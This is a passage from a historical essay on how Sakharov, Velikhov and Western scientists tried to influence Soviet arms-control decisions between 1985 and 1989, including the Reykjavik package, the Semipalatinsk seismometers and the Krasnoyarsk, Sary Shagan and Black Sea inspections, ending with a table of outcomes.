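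The KGB recorded the conversation and sent Gorbachev a transcript of parts of it. Somebody underlined von Hippel's remarks that Soviet warheads were more powerful than American ones, but that Soviet designers were about five years behind in making them lighter for the same power. The same person underlined Sakharov's statement that missiles in underground silos carried a much larger share of Soviet than of American warheads, and his response to an invitation from Senator Edward Kennedy. Sakharov said that he could not travel abroad without very strong foreign pressure, and that such an effort would be "disproportionate to the goal".

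Von Hippel, who received a copy after the Soviet collapse, does not know whether Gorbachev or the KGB did the underlining. None of the underlined passages he describes concerns the package. If Gorbachev marked them, he was looking for facts about the nuclear balance, and the underlining does not show what he thought of Sakharov's advice. The date of delivery is also uncertain. The Bukovsky Archive's *1987 and 1988*, a catalogue of Party and KGB documents, dates the covering note to 1 January, six weeks before the conversation. That must be a mistake, so the catalogue cannot show whether Gorbachev had the transcript before the Politburo met on 26 February.

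### Sakharov's case against the package

About 250 people attended the scientists' forum, which ran from 14 to 16 February. Stone found Sakharov tense and surrounded by cameras. Sakharov spoke about long-range weapons, missile defence and nuclear testing, and considered his speech on missile defence the most important.

Sakharov began by arguing that SDI would not work, for much the same reasons that Velikhov's Committee of Soviet Scientists had given in 1984. He said it could do little against cruise missiles, which fly low, and called it a "Maginot line in space", after the French border fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. He also rejected the common fear that even a leaky shield could stop a weakened retaliatory strike. He thought a retaliatory strike would not necessarily be much weaker and could use most of the same methods to get through.

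He then set out what he called a "seemingly serious argument" for the package, which was that a shield too weak to stop the existing Soviet force might stop a smaller one. If the Soviet Union had 6,000 warheads and an American first strike destroyed 80 per cent of them, the remaining 1,200 would overwhelm a shield that could stop 600. If the Soviet Union first cut its force to 3,000, the same strike would leave 600, and the shield would stop them all. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, had recently called for early deployment of a network of space stations, each carrying several dozen small missiles.

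Sakharov replied that the United States was very unlikely to deploy SDI once cuts had begun, because the programme would lose its popularity and prominent American politicians were convinced that Congress would not allow deployment. If they were wrong, the Soviet Union could stop reducing its forces, build mobile missiles and cruise missiles, and speed up work on anti-satellite weapons. This would cost more than the cuts, but no more than keeping the package and continuing the arms race. Even if SDI was deployed, giving up the package would therefore leave the Soviet Union no worse off than its existing policy would, and the likely result was much better.

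Sakharov thought the Soviet Union should build mobile missiles in any case. A missile with ten warheads, aimed two to a silo, could destroy five missiles on the ground. A country that kept most of its warheads in silos might therefore feel forced to fire first in a crisis. Because the Soviet Union depended on silos far more than the United States did, he wanted the deepest cuts made to Soviet silo missiles and the new American MX. He admitted this would be harder to negotiate than equal percentage cuts.

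The weak point in his case was timing, because the Soviet Union would have to replace its missiles about as fast as the Americans could put stations into orbit. Weinberger's network would have taken several years to build, which would have given some warning, but a country that reacted too late might fall behind. Sakharov and Stone discussed this in the flat and disagreed about when the cuts should stop. Stone would have stopped them if the United States violated the ABM Treaty, read strictly to ban tests in space. Sakharov would have waited until the United States deployed SDI. His rule would have made cuts easier to agree on, but the Americans could have tested for years and been much closer to a working system before the Soviet Union reacted.

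Sakharov also overstated the danger of keeping the package when he said deployment of SDI would then be "inevitable". Congress had its own reasons to restrain the programme. Later that year Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned Reagan that funding would fall sharply if the administration reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow tests in space. This supports Sakharov's prediction that Congress would hold SDI back, but also suggests that Congress might have done so without Soviet concessions.

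Sakharov's other speeches were just as independent. He told the forum that progress on disarmament would be extremely difficult unless the Soviet Union released its prisoners of conscience and gave its people more freedom. He also warned the West not to try to ruin the Soviet economy through an arms race, and said there was no chance that the country would collapse, though it did so less than five years later. He had campaigned against fallout, but he did not support a complete test ban. He said that deep underground tests did no environmental damage and that a ban would do little to slow the arms race, because designers could check most new weapons without explosions. In 1958 he had used the ability to check weapons without explosions as a reason to stop testing. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in August 1985 and asked the Americans to join him, but Sakharov now called the question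 secondary.

### The objections

Sakharov wrote that Velikhov and Kokoshin, the leading military analyst on Velikhov's committee, "argued at length against some of my ideas". He took this as a sign that his ideas were important, but did not record their arguments. Von Hippel remembers that Soviet nuclear strategists heavily criticised the proposal to untie the package. The critics probably argued that a reduced force could not get through a missile shield, since this was the argument Sakharov took most trouble to answer. They could also have argued that the Soviet Union would lose its bargaining power. The Americans wanted cuts in large Soviet missiles, and if Moscow granted them without conditions, Washington would have little reason to discuss weapons in space.

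It was strange for Velikhov to oppose Sakharov on this point, because he had been saying since 1983 that the Soviet Union could defeat SDI cheaply. If he was right, Moscow had little reason to delay the cuts over SDI. But he was also working for the government. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, he had recently visited Nitze in Washington, with Moscow's permission to explore his own views but not to negotiate. Nitze told him that only the official delegations could negotiate, which annoyed him. Velikhov could hardly carry messages for the leadership and reject its main negotiating position in front of the foreign press, though he had helped to organise a meeting where Sakharov could reject it.

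*Pravda* reported that Sakharov had criticised SDI and proposed his own way to cut nuclear weapons by half. It left out his call to abandon the package, so its readers would have thought he supported the government's position. Western radio stations also gave an incomplete account, and Sakharov released the full text to *TIME*.

The omission did not keep Sakharov's proposal from Gorbachev, who heard it ten days before the Politburo made its decision. At a Kremlin event that closed the forum, von Hippel summarised its conclusions for Gorbachev and a large audience, and he included Sakharov's recommendations. The Soviet government circulated Gorbachev's own speech of 16 February to other countries through the United Nations as *Letter dated 17 February 1987 from the Permanent Representative* (1987).

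### What the Politburo changed

On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a long memorandum analysing what prominent Americans had said on a visit to Moscow that month. The visitors included the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance. Yakovlev argued for separating the issues in the package, mainly because of public opinion in Europe and the United States. The National Security Archive (2019) calls his memorandum the "single most powerful argument" for doing so.

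The Politburo met the next day and agreed. The same day, the Soviet Union exploded a nuclear device at its test site in Kazakhstan, ending Gorbachev's eighteen-month moratorium. On 28 February Gorbachev announced the new position on television, while Yuli Vorontsov, the chief Soviet negotiator, presented it to the Americans in Geneva.

In the statement Vorontsov delivered, the Soviet Union offered to sign a separate treaty on medium-range missiles in Europe without delay, but said that an agreement to cut long-range missiles should "certainly be contingent" on keeping weapons out of space. Von Hippel writes that the Soviet leadership endorsed Sakharov's view two weeks after the forum. This overstates their agreement, because Sakharov had wanted cuts in long-range, medium-range and battlefield missiles to go ahead without waiting for a deal on SDI.

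The remaining disputes over the treaty concerned the missiles themselves. Vorontsov met Nitze that evening and objected to an American plan to convert Pershing IIs into shorter-range missiles, because it would be hard to tell the two apart. Nitze suggested that both countries simplify matters by giving up the 100 warheads each was due to keep. Gorbachev accepted this in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles*. He and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December, a date recorded in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. It eliminated about 2,700 missiles, most of them Soviet.

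### Why Gorbachev untied part of the package

In his book *Perestroika*, published later that year, Gorbachev wrote that the forum had made a great impression on him and that he discussed it with the Politburo, which decided to "untie the Reykjavik package and separate the problem of medium-range missiles". This passage is the best evidence that the scientists influenced the decision, but in it he credited the discussions as a whole and did not mention Sakharov. He was also writing for foreign readers and had reason to flatter the forum's famous guests.

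The limits of the decision are evidence against giving Sakharov the main credit. His argument about SDI concerned the long-range missiles that deterred an American attack, and Gorbachev still made cuts to those conditional on limits to SDI. Soviet medium-range missiles could not reach the mainland United States, so removing them would not make it easier for SDI to protect American cities. Gorbachev could give them up even if he thought Sakharov was entirely wrong about missile defence.

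Yakovlev's argument fits the decision better. European voters cared most about the missiles stationed in Europe, and the Soviet government appealed to them directly in its statement of 28 February. It recalled that the West had repeatedly promised a quick agreement if Moscow took medium-range missiles out of the package, and invited the Americans to prove they had meant it. Still, Yakovlev wrote only a day before the Politburo met, and a single memorandum is unlikely to have reversed a major policy that quickly. He may have been giving Gorbachev arguments for a step Gorbachev was already considering.

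Confidence in countermeasures to SDI made the decision seem less risky. Von Hippel credits Velikhov's group with convincing Gorbachev that countermeasures would work, and quotes Gorbachev's estimate that they would need only a tenth of what the Americans invested. The detailed programmes cannot explain the February decision, because by Podvig's dates they reached the Defence Council only in July. Gorbachev had heard the general argument by 1985 and still insisted on the package at Reykjavik. Velikhov's advice may have assured him that concessions were safe, but it does not explain why he made one in February.

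Gorbachev had wanted deep cuts for some time, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. In an interview published by the Gorbachev Foundation (2012), he said the whole leadership had concluded that placing medium-range missiles in Europe was a mistake, because it had allowed the Americans to bring in their Pershings. He was speaking 25 years later and may have overstated how united his colleagues were. But if most of them did agree, the treaty would have removed a threat in exchange for missiles they already regretted deploying.

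Stone thought that American politics mattered too. Reagan was in trouble over secret arms sales to Iran, and Stone presented the Soviet offer in his report as a way to rescue him. Making an offer when Reagan badly needed a success would have suited Gorbachev, though Stone had no inside knowledge of the Politburo's reasoning.

Most likely, Gorbachev already wanted a treaty, and Yakovlev and the American visitors helped convince him to start with Europe. Sakharov's speech probably made the change easier to defend, since the designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb had said publicly that it would not endanger the country. The historian Roy Medvedev, Sakharov's old ally, told Stone that same week that Sakharov could play a useful part but not a decisive one. The surviving papers cannot show how much weight Gorbachev gave each adviser. He wrote his account in *Perestroika* after the event, and nobody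 knows who marked the KGB transcript.

The Soviet leadership took longer to follow the rest of Sakharov's advice. Gorbachev was still attacking SDI in January 1988, and Soviet diplomats linked it to cuts in long-range missiles until 1989. Von Hippel writes that by 2017 the number of warheads deployed on each country's long-range missiles had fallen by a factor of about five since the conversation in the flat. Stone was only partly right that Reagan's successors would drop SDI. They lost interest in a shield in space but kept spending about $5 billion a year on missile defence, and President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in 2002. Sakharov's main prediction, that the Americans would not deploy SDI while the cuts were under way, was much more accurate.

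### The prisoners' list and the new parliament

Velikhov and Sakharov remained on working terms after their public disagreement. When Velikhov set up an international foundation in Moscow to work on global problems, he invited Sakharov to join its board. Sakharov insisted on calling it the International Foundation for the Survival and Development of Humanity. When von Hippel objected that the name was long, Sakharov asked whether he wanted to leave out survival, development or humanity.

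Gorbachev received the board in the Kremlin on 15 January 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Sakharov Meets Gorbachev* (1988) calls it Gorbachev's first meeting with any dissident. Sakharov thanked him for "restoring my freedom and responsibility", and Gorbachev said he was glad to hear him connect the two words. Sakharov later reminded Gorbachev that he had raised the question of political prisoners by telephone from Gorky, and produced a list of 200 people he said the state was still holding for their views. Gorbachev warned against going too fast, mentioning the chaos that Mao's Red Guards had caused in China, and let an aide take the list.

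A year later Sakharov said that "the majority of prisoners of conscience have been freed". The list may have helped some of them, but according to the Bukovsky Archive's catalogue, the state had eased the terms for releasing political prisoners by February 1987. Gorbachev had begun the releases himself, and Sakharov pressed him to finish them.

In 1989 Sakharov won a seat in the Congress of People's Deputies, a new parliament whose debates the state broadcast live. He could now address Gorbachev, who presided, and the whole country directly, without relying on a minister or a foreign newspaper. He drafted a new constitution based on democracy and human rights, and campaigned to repeal Article 6 of the existing one, which gave the Communist Party the leading role in government. He spoke for the repeal again shortly before he died of a heart attack on 14 December, aged 68.

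According to the KGB's report on Sakharov's funeral, in the Bukovsky Archive's *Mourning Sakharov's death* (2017), the mourners at the cemetery included Lech Walesa, the leader of the Polish trade union Solidarity, and the American ambassador. Yuri Afanasyev, a fellow deputy, called for the country's democrats to unite in a single bloc named after Sakharov. Three months later the Congress repealed Article 6.

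## Bringing foreign scientists into secret sites, 1986 to 1989

Velikhov argued with the weapons ministries in 1985 and lost. From 1986 he also invited foreign scientists to take measurements at secret Soviet sites. The measurements could answer an American accusation, and once the visitors had arrived, officials who wanted to keep the site closed would have to expel them in front of the world's press. He did this at a nuclear test site, a radar station, a warship and a laser range, though the laser range took two attempts.

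### A moratorium that Washington called unverifiable

On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced a nuclear test moratorium, to begin on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. It would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined, and he later extended it several times. The Reagan administration replied that the Soviet Union had just finished testing a new generation of warheads, while the United States still needed tests for its MX and Trident II missiles and for an X-ray laser that Edward Teller was promoting. It also said nobody could verify a halt, and officials suggested the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions at Semipalatinsk, their main test site, in Kazakhstan.

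American opponents of a ban said the Soviet military could cheat by waiting for an earthquake and setting off a bomb while the ground was still shaking. A recording that von Hippel later showed to Gorbachev suggests how hard this would have been. On 14 September 1979 an earthquake of magnitude 5.8 struck near the Aleutian Islands, and on the same day 500 tons of chemical explosive went off at Semipalatinsk. NORSAR, an American-Norwegian array of seismometers, recorded both. In vibrations of 1.2 to 3.2 cycles a second, the record shows only the earthquake. Between 3.2 and 5.2 cycles a second the earthquake is much weaker, and the explosion stands out clearly, although it was 4,000 kilometres from the array.

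Half a kiloton is about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield and a three-hundredth of the 150-kiloton limit that the two governments then set for their underground tests. In an interview six years later, von Hippel called the explosion a small nuclear test, but in his earlier article he cited the array's report and described it as chemical.

The recording did not rule out every way to cheat. In 1958 American negotiators had raised the possibility of exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. Stations close to the test site could detect weaker signals than an array in Norway could, which was the technical case for putting instruments inside the Soviet Union.

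### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Velikhov raised the idea with von Hippel in the autumn of 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen for the centenary of the physicist Niels Bohr. He said that since Washington was not interested in verifying a moratorium, perhaps a private organisation would like to check that the Soviet Union was not testing.

Von Hippel found three candidates: Parliamentarians for Global Action, an association of legislators from many countries; Jack Evernden, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey; and Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Cochran had written to Reagan and Gorbachev himself and was ready to give up after learning that the Soviet foreign ministry would not accept his plan. Jeremy Stone advised him to try the Academy of Sciences instead, and in March 1986 an Academy delegation under Roald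 Sagdeev gave the idea a friendly hearing in Virginia.

In April von Hippel accompanied the Parliamentarians to see Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister. As von Hippel described it in 1989, the two sides read each other polite statements over tea and cookies. Von Hippel then took the group to Velikhov, who began by asking, "Do you have any good ideas?" By the end of the conversation they had agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the next month.

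The workshop quickly eliminated two of the candidates. The Parliamentarians could go ahead only if the United States joined the moratorium, and Evernden needed the support of the US government, which opposed the project. Cochran had brought the chairman of the NRDC's board, Adrian DeWind, who could commit the organisation immediately. On 28 May DeWind and Velikhov signed an agreement to put three stations around Semipalatinsk and to let Soviet scientists do the same near the Nevada test site. Time's *Public Squabbles, Private Deal* described the document as two hastily typed pages with two typographical errors.

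Velikhov had just come back from Chernobyl, where he had received a large dose of radiation while advising on the burning reactor. According to von Hippel and colleagues, he urged the Americans to come in about a month, without waiting for a Soviet team to get permission to visit Nevada. The NRDC raised $1 million from American foundations, and Charles Archambeau, a seismologist at the University of Colorado, recruited the scientists. They began setting up the first station on 9 July. Accounts of its distance from the test site range from 100 to 200 kilometres.

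In *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), a long interview about his career, von Hippel tells the best-known story about the project. Gorbachev took the plan to the Politburo, where hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activities with nothing in return. When Gorbachev and Velikhov were alone afterwards, Gorbachev suggested dropping the plan. Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

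The documents complicate this story, which von Hippel heard from Velikhov. The Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) approved the stations on 9 July, the day the team started work. It accepted a memorandum that six senior officials had signed on 25 June, including Foreign Minister Shevardnadze, the defence minister, a KGB general and Yefim Slavsky, who had been Sakharov's minister and still held the post. The leadership had therefore been considering the plan for at least two weeks before anyone installed an instrument. But the Americans were in Moscow by 5 July, so Velikhov could have given his answer between then and the approval. Their early arrival probably made it embarrassing to refuse them, but Velikhov still needed the Politburo's consent.

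Velikhov also had to make a concession to the armed forces. Hoffman (2010) writes in *The Glasnost tours*, a collection of documents from Vitaly Kataev's papers, that the military strongly opposed the experiment, and that to satisfy it Velikhov and Cochran agreed to switch off the instruments if testing resumed. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1986), which the Academy and the NRDC signed on 5 July, states that the research did not need to record nuclear tests. The stations could help detect a secret explosion during the moratorium, but they would not give the Americans data on Soviet warheads after it ended.

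### What the stations changed

The project had its quickest effect in the US Congress. On 8 August Representative Edward Markey held up the first seismogram in the House, which then voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union kept to its own halt. The Reagan and Bush administrations resisted. In 1992 Congress passed a law that phased out American testing, and the United States has not tested since September of that year. Von Hippel traces the law to the stations in Kazakhstan. The stations had removed the most convenient objection to a ban, but by 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and that must have mattered more to many of those who voted.

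The stations did not persuade Moscow to extend the moratorium. In December, the draft *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986) planned for its expiry and gave the defence ministry and the Military-Industrial Commission a week to propose tests for 1987. Testing resumed in February. Even so, von Hippel thought in 1989 that the project had probably had more political impact than the moratorium, because it showed, before the Soviet government signed the treaty on medium-range missiles, that it would accept monitoring on its territory. The scientific work also continued, and in September 1987 the American and Soviet teams set off chemical explosions near the test site to measure how well the rock there carried seismic waves.

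### The refusal at Sary Shagan

In February 1987 Velikhov tried to repeat an earlier success, this time at Sary Shagan, the missile-defence test range in Kazakhstan. *Soviet Military Power*, the Pentagon's annual illustrated booklet, had claimed in 1985 that two ground-based lasers there could attack satellites. In his *Reference note* of 7 February, Velikhov proposed that Gorbachev close the Moscow forum by inviting five to eight American scientists and journalists to see the site. He wrote that the buildings held satellite-tracking equipment with thousands of times less power than a weapon would need. He presented the suddenness of the invitation as a security measure, since the visitors would have only four hours, including travel.

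Velikhov reported that Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, was "50 per cent in favor, 50 per cent against", and that the commander of air defence was opposed. The Party's defence-industry staff then argued in *On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov* that the truth would be humiliating. One of the lasers looked "like a museum item", they wrote, and both installations used parts from the early 1970s. They expected Americans to conclude either that Soviet technology was backward or that their hosts were hiding something better. They also found it "absolutely unclear why we have to prove our lack of means" to weaken SDI.

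This last point was reasonable for a military planner, because an opponent who overestimates a country's weapons may be more careful. But the Americans were using their overestimate to raise money for SDI, which the Soviet leadership wanted to stop. The staff also contradicted Velikhov on a matter of fact, saying that one of the two installations was a mock-up for guiding laser weapons and that any specialist would see it was not a tracking device. Velikhov described himself in his note as the scientific director of this work, so he should have known what the installation was.

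On 12 February the leadership turned Velikhov down. In a note attached to the Central Committee's *About the proposal of comrade Y. P Velikhov* (1987), the head of the KGB, the Politburo member in charge of the defence industry and Akhromeyev predicted that foreigners would see the visit as "a rather primitive propaganda trick". In 1986 Velikhov had brought the leadership a signed agreement with foreigners who had money and were about to arrive. This time he asked for permission before he had invited anyone, and his opponents could simply refuse. He was also asking for more. The seismologists had worked on open hillsides far from any weapon, but visitors to Sary Shagan would have passed parts of Moscow's new missile defence.

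### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Seven months later Velikhov took Americans to a radar site that violated the ABM Treaty. In 1983 American satellites had spotted the huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, because a radar facing the interior could guide interceptors to incoming warheads. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

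Katayev (1986), an official in Moscow, admitted in a note of 24 December that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. That same month, in the interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Velikhov answered a question about the radar by citing his government's official explanation. He also told Paul Nitze, the American negotiator, that the radar was not operating yet. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze replied that this missed the purpose of the limits on radars, which was to give early warning that a country was preparing a nationwide defence. The other side would lose that warning if it waited until the radar was working.

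In early September 1987, with Gorbachev's personal approval, Velikhov brought Cochran, several members of Congress and some journalists to the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Americans took more than a thousand photographs and an hour of video without interference. Cochran's group concluded from the spacing of the radar's sensors that it could give early warning of an attack but could not direct a battle against incoming warheads. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* quoted Cochran as saying, "We found that Krasnoyarsk is not a threat, although it is a violation."

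The CIA had reached much the same conclusion in a secret report of June 1986. The agency thought the radar was meant to close a gap in the early-warning network, and that the builders had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. American intelligence therefore learned little from the visit, but Congress and the public learned of a judgment that the administration had kept to itself. The visit also undermined the Soviet denial, since anyone could now see a photograph of the radar in the middle of Siberia.

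The Soviet leadership was slow to agree to dismantle the radar. On 23 October Gorbachev offered to stop construction for a year, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, replied that the radar had to be dismantled. In November five senior officials, including Shevardnadze, still advised in a memorandum that Moscow should get something in return. In 1988 Shevardnadze offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for an agreed period, as a second State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records, though he said it would be a pity to lose equipment that both countries could use. In 1989 he publicly admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and claimed that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls the claim dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the November memorandum.

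American pressure to dismantle the radar was constant and probably did more than the visit to bring this about. Velikhov helped by making the old explanation useless in the Soviet Union, where officials could no longer argue that they were protecting a secret.

### A warhead in the Black Sea

The last of these tours, in July 1989, began with a cruise missile. The two governments were negotiating cuts in long-range weapons, and the Soviet side wanted to include nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The Americans, who were ahead in these missiles, objected that nobody could tell a nuclear one from a conventional one.

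Valeri Barsukov, who directed the Academy's geochemistry institute, told Velikhov that he could detect a warhead from kilometres away by its effect on the surrounding air. Velikhov passed this on to Gorbachev without checking it, and in December 1987 Gorbachev announced that Soviet scientists could verify nuclear weapons on ships without going aboard. Sagdeev thought the idea was nonsense. Two months later the Committee of Soviet Scientists brought American colleagues a paper in which it reported finding no technical basis for Gorbachev's statement. Sagdeev and von Hippel then organised a joint study of what detectors could do, and Cochran proposed to Velikhov that they test detectors on an actual warhead.

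Gorbachev agreed, and on 5 July American and Soviet scientists boarded the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta. The ship carried one nuclear cruise missile in a launch tube on deck. The Americans placed a detector, a germanium crystal cooled with liquid nitrogen, on the tube directly above the warhead. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays of particular energies, so measuring those energies can identify the material. In about 20 minutes, the detector picked up the characteristic peaks of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 through roughly 8 centimetres of steel. It also found traces of uranium-232, which barely occurs in nature and showed that some of the bomb's uranium had previously been through a reactor.

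A group from the Kurchatov Institute used a method better suited to inspections. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons, which pass through metal more easily than gamma rays do. The group flew a neutron detector past the ship on a helicopter and detected the warhead from up to 70 metres away, where the count was about one neutron a second. The count falls with the square of the distance, so at one kilometre the same detector would have registered one neutron every three or four minutes, even if the air had absorbed none. Barsukov's institute also took part, with a large set of gamma-ray counters on a passing landing ship, but failed to detect the warhead.

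The experiment was easier than a real inspection would have been, because the tube stood unshielded on an open deck. Inspecting submarines, or warheads stored deep in a ship's hull, would have been much harder. The Americans still refused to include sea-launched cruise missiles in the treaty, and in June 1990 agreed only to a separate political limit of 880 on each side. Both countries took the missiles off their ships in 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart. The measurements on the *Slava* had little to do with that withdrawal.

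Yuli Khariton, still the scientific head of the Installation, had opposed the experiment because he feared that the gamma rays would reveal the warhead's design. He was right about the physics, since designers at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, calculated the gamma rays that every design they could think of would emit and found one that matched fairly well. Von Hippel, who heard about the protest from Khariton himself in 1991, doubts that Soviet security suffered. He may be right, but secrecy at the Installation was meant to prevent this kind of disclosure, and Gorbachev had overruled the country's most senior weapons designer on a question within his own field.

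### The lasers at last

From Yalta, Velikhov took the visitors to Chelyabinsk-40, a closed town in the Urals that made plutonium for weapons. On 8 July they reached Sary Shagan, two years after the leadership had refused to let them in. In the buildings that *Soviet Military Power* had pictured, they found a set of ruby lasers totalling about 100 watts and a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser. The United States was then testing a laser of about a megawatt, 50 times as powerful as the larger Soviet one. One American weapons expert called the Soviet lasers "toys" when the group showed him photographs.

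The visitors had shown that the Pentagon was wrong about these buildings, but not that the whole range was harmless. The leadership's 1987 paper listed a third installation at Sary Shagan, a gas laser of about 0.7 megawatts for use against aircraft. It was 35 times as powerful as anything the visitors reported finding, and nearly as powerful as the American laser. The Party's staff said it had no connection with satellites, and it may not have been there by 1989. But anyone who relied only on the visitors' account would have underestimated Soviet laser work. The hosts also refused to discuss laser research at other sites.

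Velikhov acknowledged after the visit that the installation had begun in the 1960s as a project to shoot down missiles with lasers. He had not told the Central Committee this in 1987. A Pentagon spokesman said that the Defense Intelligence Agency "remains very comfortable with its estimate". By then the estimate mattered less in Washington, where Congress had already limited SDI to research.

### Foreigners as messengers

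Soviet reformers also used foreigners to carry arguments to Soviet leaders. Andrei Kokoshin, Velikhov's deputy on the Committee of Soviet Scientists, did this with non-offensive defence, the idea that a country should arm itself to stop an invasion without being able to launch one. On the border between the two German states, NATO and the Soviet bloc each had more than 20,000 tanks. Each side said its tanks were for defence, but tanks can also attack, and fear of a breakthrough had led both to deploy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Analysts in Western Europe proposed removing the tanks and heavy guns first and keeping the weapons that could stop them. Kokoshin heard their arguments at Pugwash meetings and became a leading advocate of the idea in Moscow.

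When Velikhov was planning the February 1987 forum, he asked von Hippel to suggest speakers. Von Hippel named three of the West Europeans, Anders Boserup, Robert Neild and Albrecht von Müller, which delighted Kokoshin. Von Hippel was to report the scientists' conclusions to Gorbachev, and in the car to the Kremlin Kokoshin helped him draft a few more sentences on the subject. Von Hippel realised that the reformers were using him "to provide foreign support for their proposals".

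That October von Hippel and the three Europeans wrote to Gorbachev, proposing that both alliances cut their tanks, strike aircraft, armed helicopters and long-range artillery to equal levels, well below what the weaker side then had. For example, if one side had 30,000 tanks and the other 20,000, and both cut to 15,000, the first would give up three times as many as the second. In 2013 von Hippel wrote that Kokoshin had urged them to send the letter, but in 2019 he could not remember who had suggested it and thought the idea might have come from Kokoshin.

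Gorbachev replied within weeks that the proposal was "very close to our understanding of the problem". In 1988 an American group advised the Soviet side to begin by withdrawing 1,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. In December Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks and 50,000 troops and make the remaining forces "unambiguously defensive". The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which the two alliances signed in 1990, set equal limits much like those in the letter.

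The letter may have had little influence of its own. Gorbachev's reply suggests that he already agreed with it, and Soviet analysts such as Kokoshin were advising him directly. Von Hippel suspected that somebody else had written the reply, and in 1989 he claimed only that the West Europeans' ideas had "probably helped provide the intellectual basis" for the cuts. Their support also helped Kokoshin, who came from a military family and had to persuade officers that giving up more tanks than NATO would make them safer. He could now point to Western experts who wanted limits on NATO's tanks too.

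### The charge of propaganda

American critics thought that all these visits served Soviet propaganda, and Soviet documents partly support this view. The resolution that let the seismologists in also required the Party's propaganda department to publish an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and to show the American scientists on television. The Soviet side chose which buildings to open, and Velikhov did not always tell the whole truth about them. Von Hippel and his colleagues had worried about being used since their first trip to Moscow in 1983, though von Hippel decided after a day of meetings that he and Velikhov were trying to solve the same problem.

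The visits were useful to the Soviet government, but that did not make the measurements false. American seismologists brought their own instruments to Kazakhstan, and the NRDC brought its own detector to the *Slava*. At Krasnoyarsk the visitors confirmed that the Soviet Union had broken a treaty, a finding that did not serve Soviet propaganda. The administration's objections were also partly tactical. Richard Perle was the Pentagon official most opposed to a test ban, and his aide Colonel Ed Nawrocki later explained that Perle's office had made verification its main public argument because it was a "showstopper". The NRDC's project was unwelcome because it threatened that argument. Opponents of a ban then had to say openly that they wanted to keep developing new weapons.

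Cochran blamed Soviet secrecy for the exaggerations he had gone to check. He told a Soviet reporter that "we would not have had to visit" if Moscow had published what the Americans published, and called the United States "an open book". He overstated American openness, because the US government would neither confirm nor deny that any of its ships carried nuclear weapons, and its navy opposed letting Soviet inspectors aboard to find out.

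## What decided whether the scientists' advice was taken

Soviet leaders refused six of the eleven requests in the table below, and when they agreed, they seldom did so for the scientists' reasons. The column on what the leader already wanted relies partly on judgement, because leaders rarely wrote down their aims before acting.

| Attempt | Channel | Kind of argument | What the leader already wanted | Opponents | Outcome | Cost to the scientist |
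|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958: do not test for a year | Sakharov, through Kurchatov, to Khrushchev | Technical substitutes for tests; diplomacy | To resume testing | The ministry, which was preparing tests | Refused | Kurchatov lost Khrushchev's trust |
| 1961: do not resume tests | Sakharov's note to Khrushchev | Diplomatic | To show strength over Berlin | Khrushchev himself | Refused | A scolding in front of colleagues |
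| 1962: drop the duplicate test | Sakharov to Slavsky, the rival laboratory and Khrushchev | Technical, with fallout as the motive | No known view | Slavsky | Test went ahead early | None |
| 1963: ban tests in three environments | Adamsky's memorandum, through Sakharov and Slavsky | Practical, since it needed no inspectors | A test ban without inspectors | None known | Treaty signed | None |
| 1967: give up missile defence | Sakharov's secret letter | Technical and strategic | Undecided | Probably the military | Letter ignored, article refused | None for the letter |
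| 1967–72: limit missile defence | Millionshchikov and Artsimovich, in approved talks with Americans | Technical and strategic | Moving towards negotiations | The military, according to a CIA comment | ABM Treaty | None |
| 1983–85: do not copy SDI | Velikhov's commission and committee | Technical | Cuts in missiles, but also parity | The weapons ministries | Overruled in July 1985 | None |
| 1984–87: rely on countermeasures | Velikhov's committee and his talks with Gorbachev | Technical, and about cost | Agreement with Reagan | Few, since missile designers gained | Approved in 1987 | None |
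| 1986: admit American seismometers | Velikhov, with a signed agreement | Verification | An American halt to testing | The military and Politburo hardliners | Accepted with conditions | None |
| 1987: show the Sary Shagan lasers | Velikhov's note to the leadership | Verification | An end to SDI | The military, the KGB and the Party's defence staff | Refused, then allowed in 1989 | None |
| 1987: untie the Reykjavik package | Sakharov's speech in Moscow | Strategic | A treaty with Reagan | Velikhov and Soviet strategists | Accepted for medium-range missiles in Europe | None |

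Scientists were rarely punished for their advice on weapons. Sakharov lost his clearance over an essay published abroad, although his secret letter of the year before had made the same case against missile defence. But confidentiality did not protect a weapons designer who objected to the actions of the police. In 1967 Sakharov also wrote privately to Brezhnev on behalf of four prisoners, and the ministry soon cut his salary by almost half.

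### How far the memoirs distort the record

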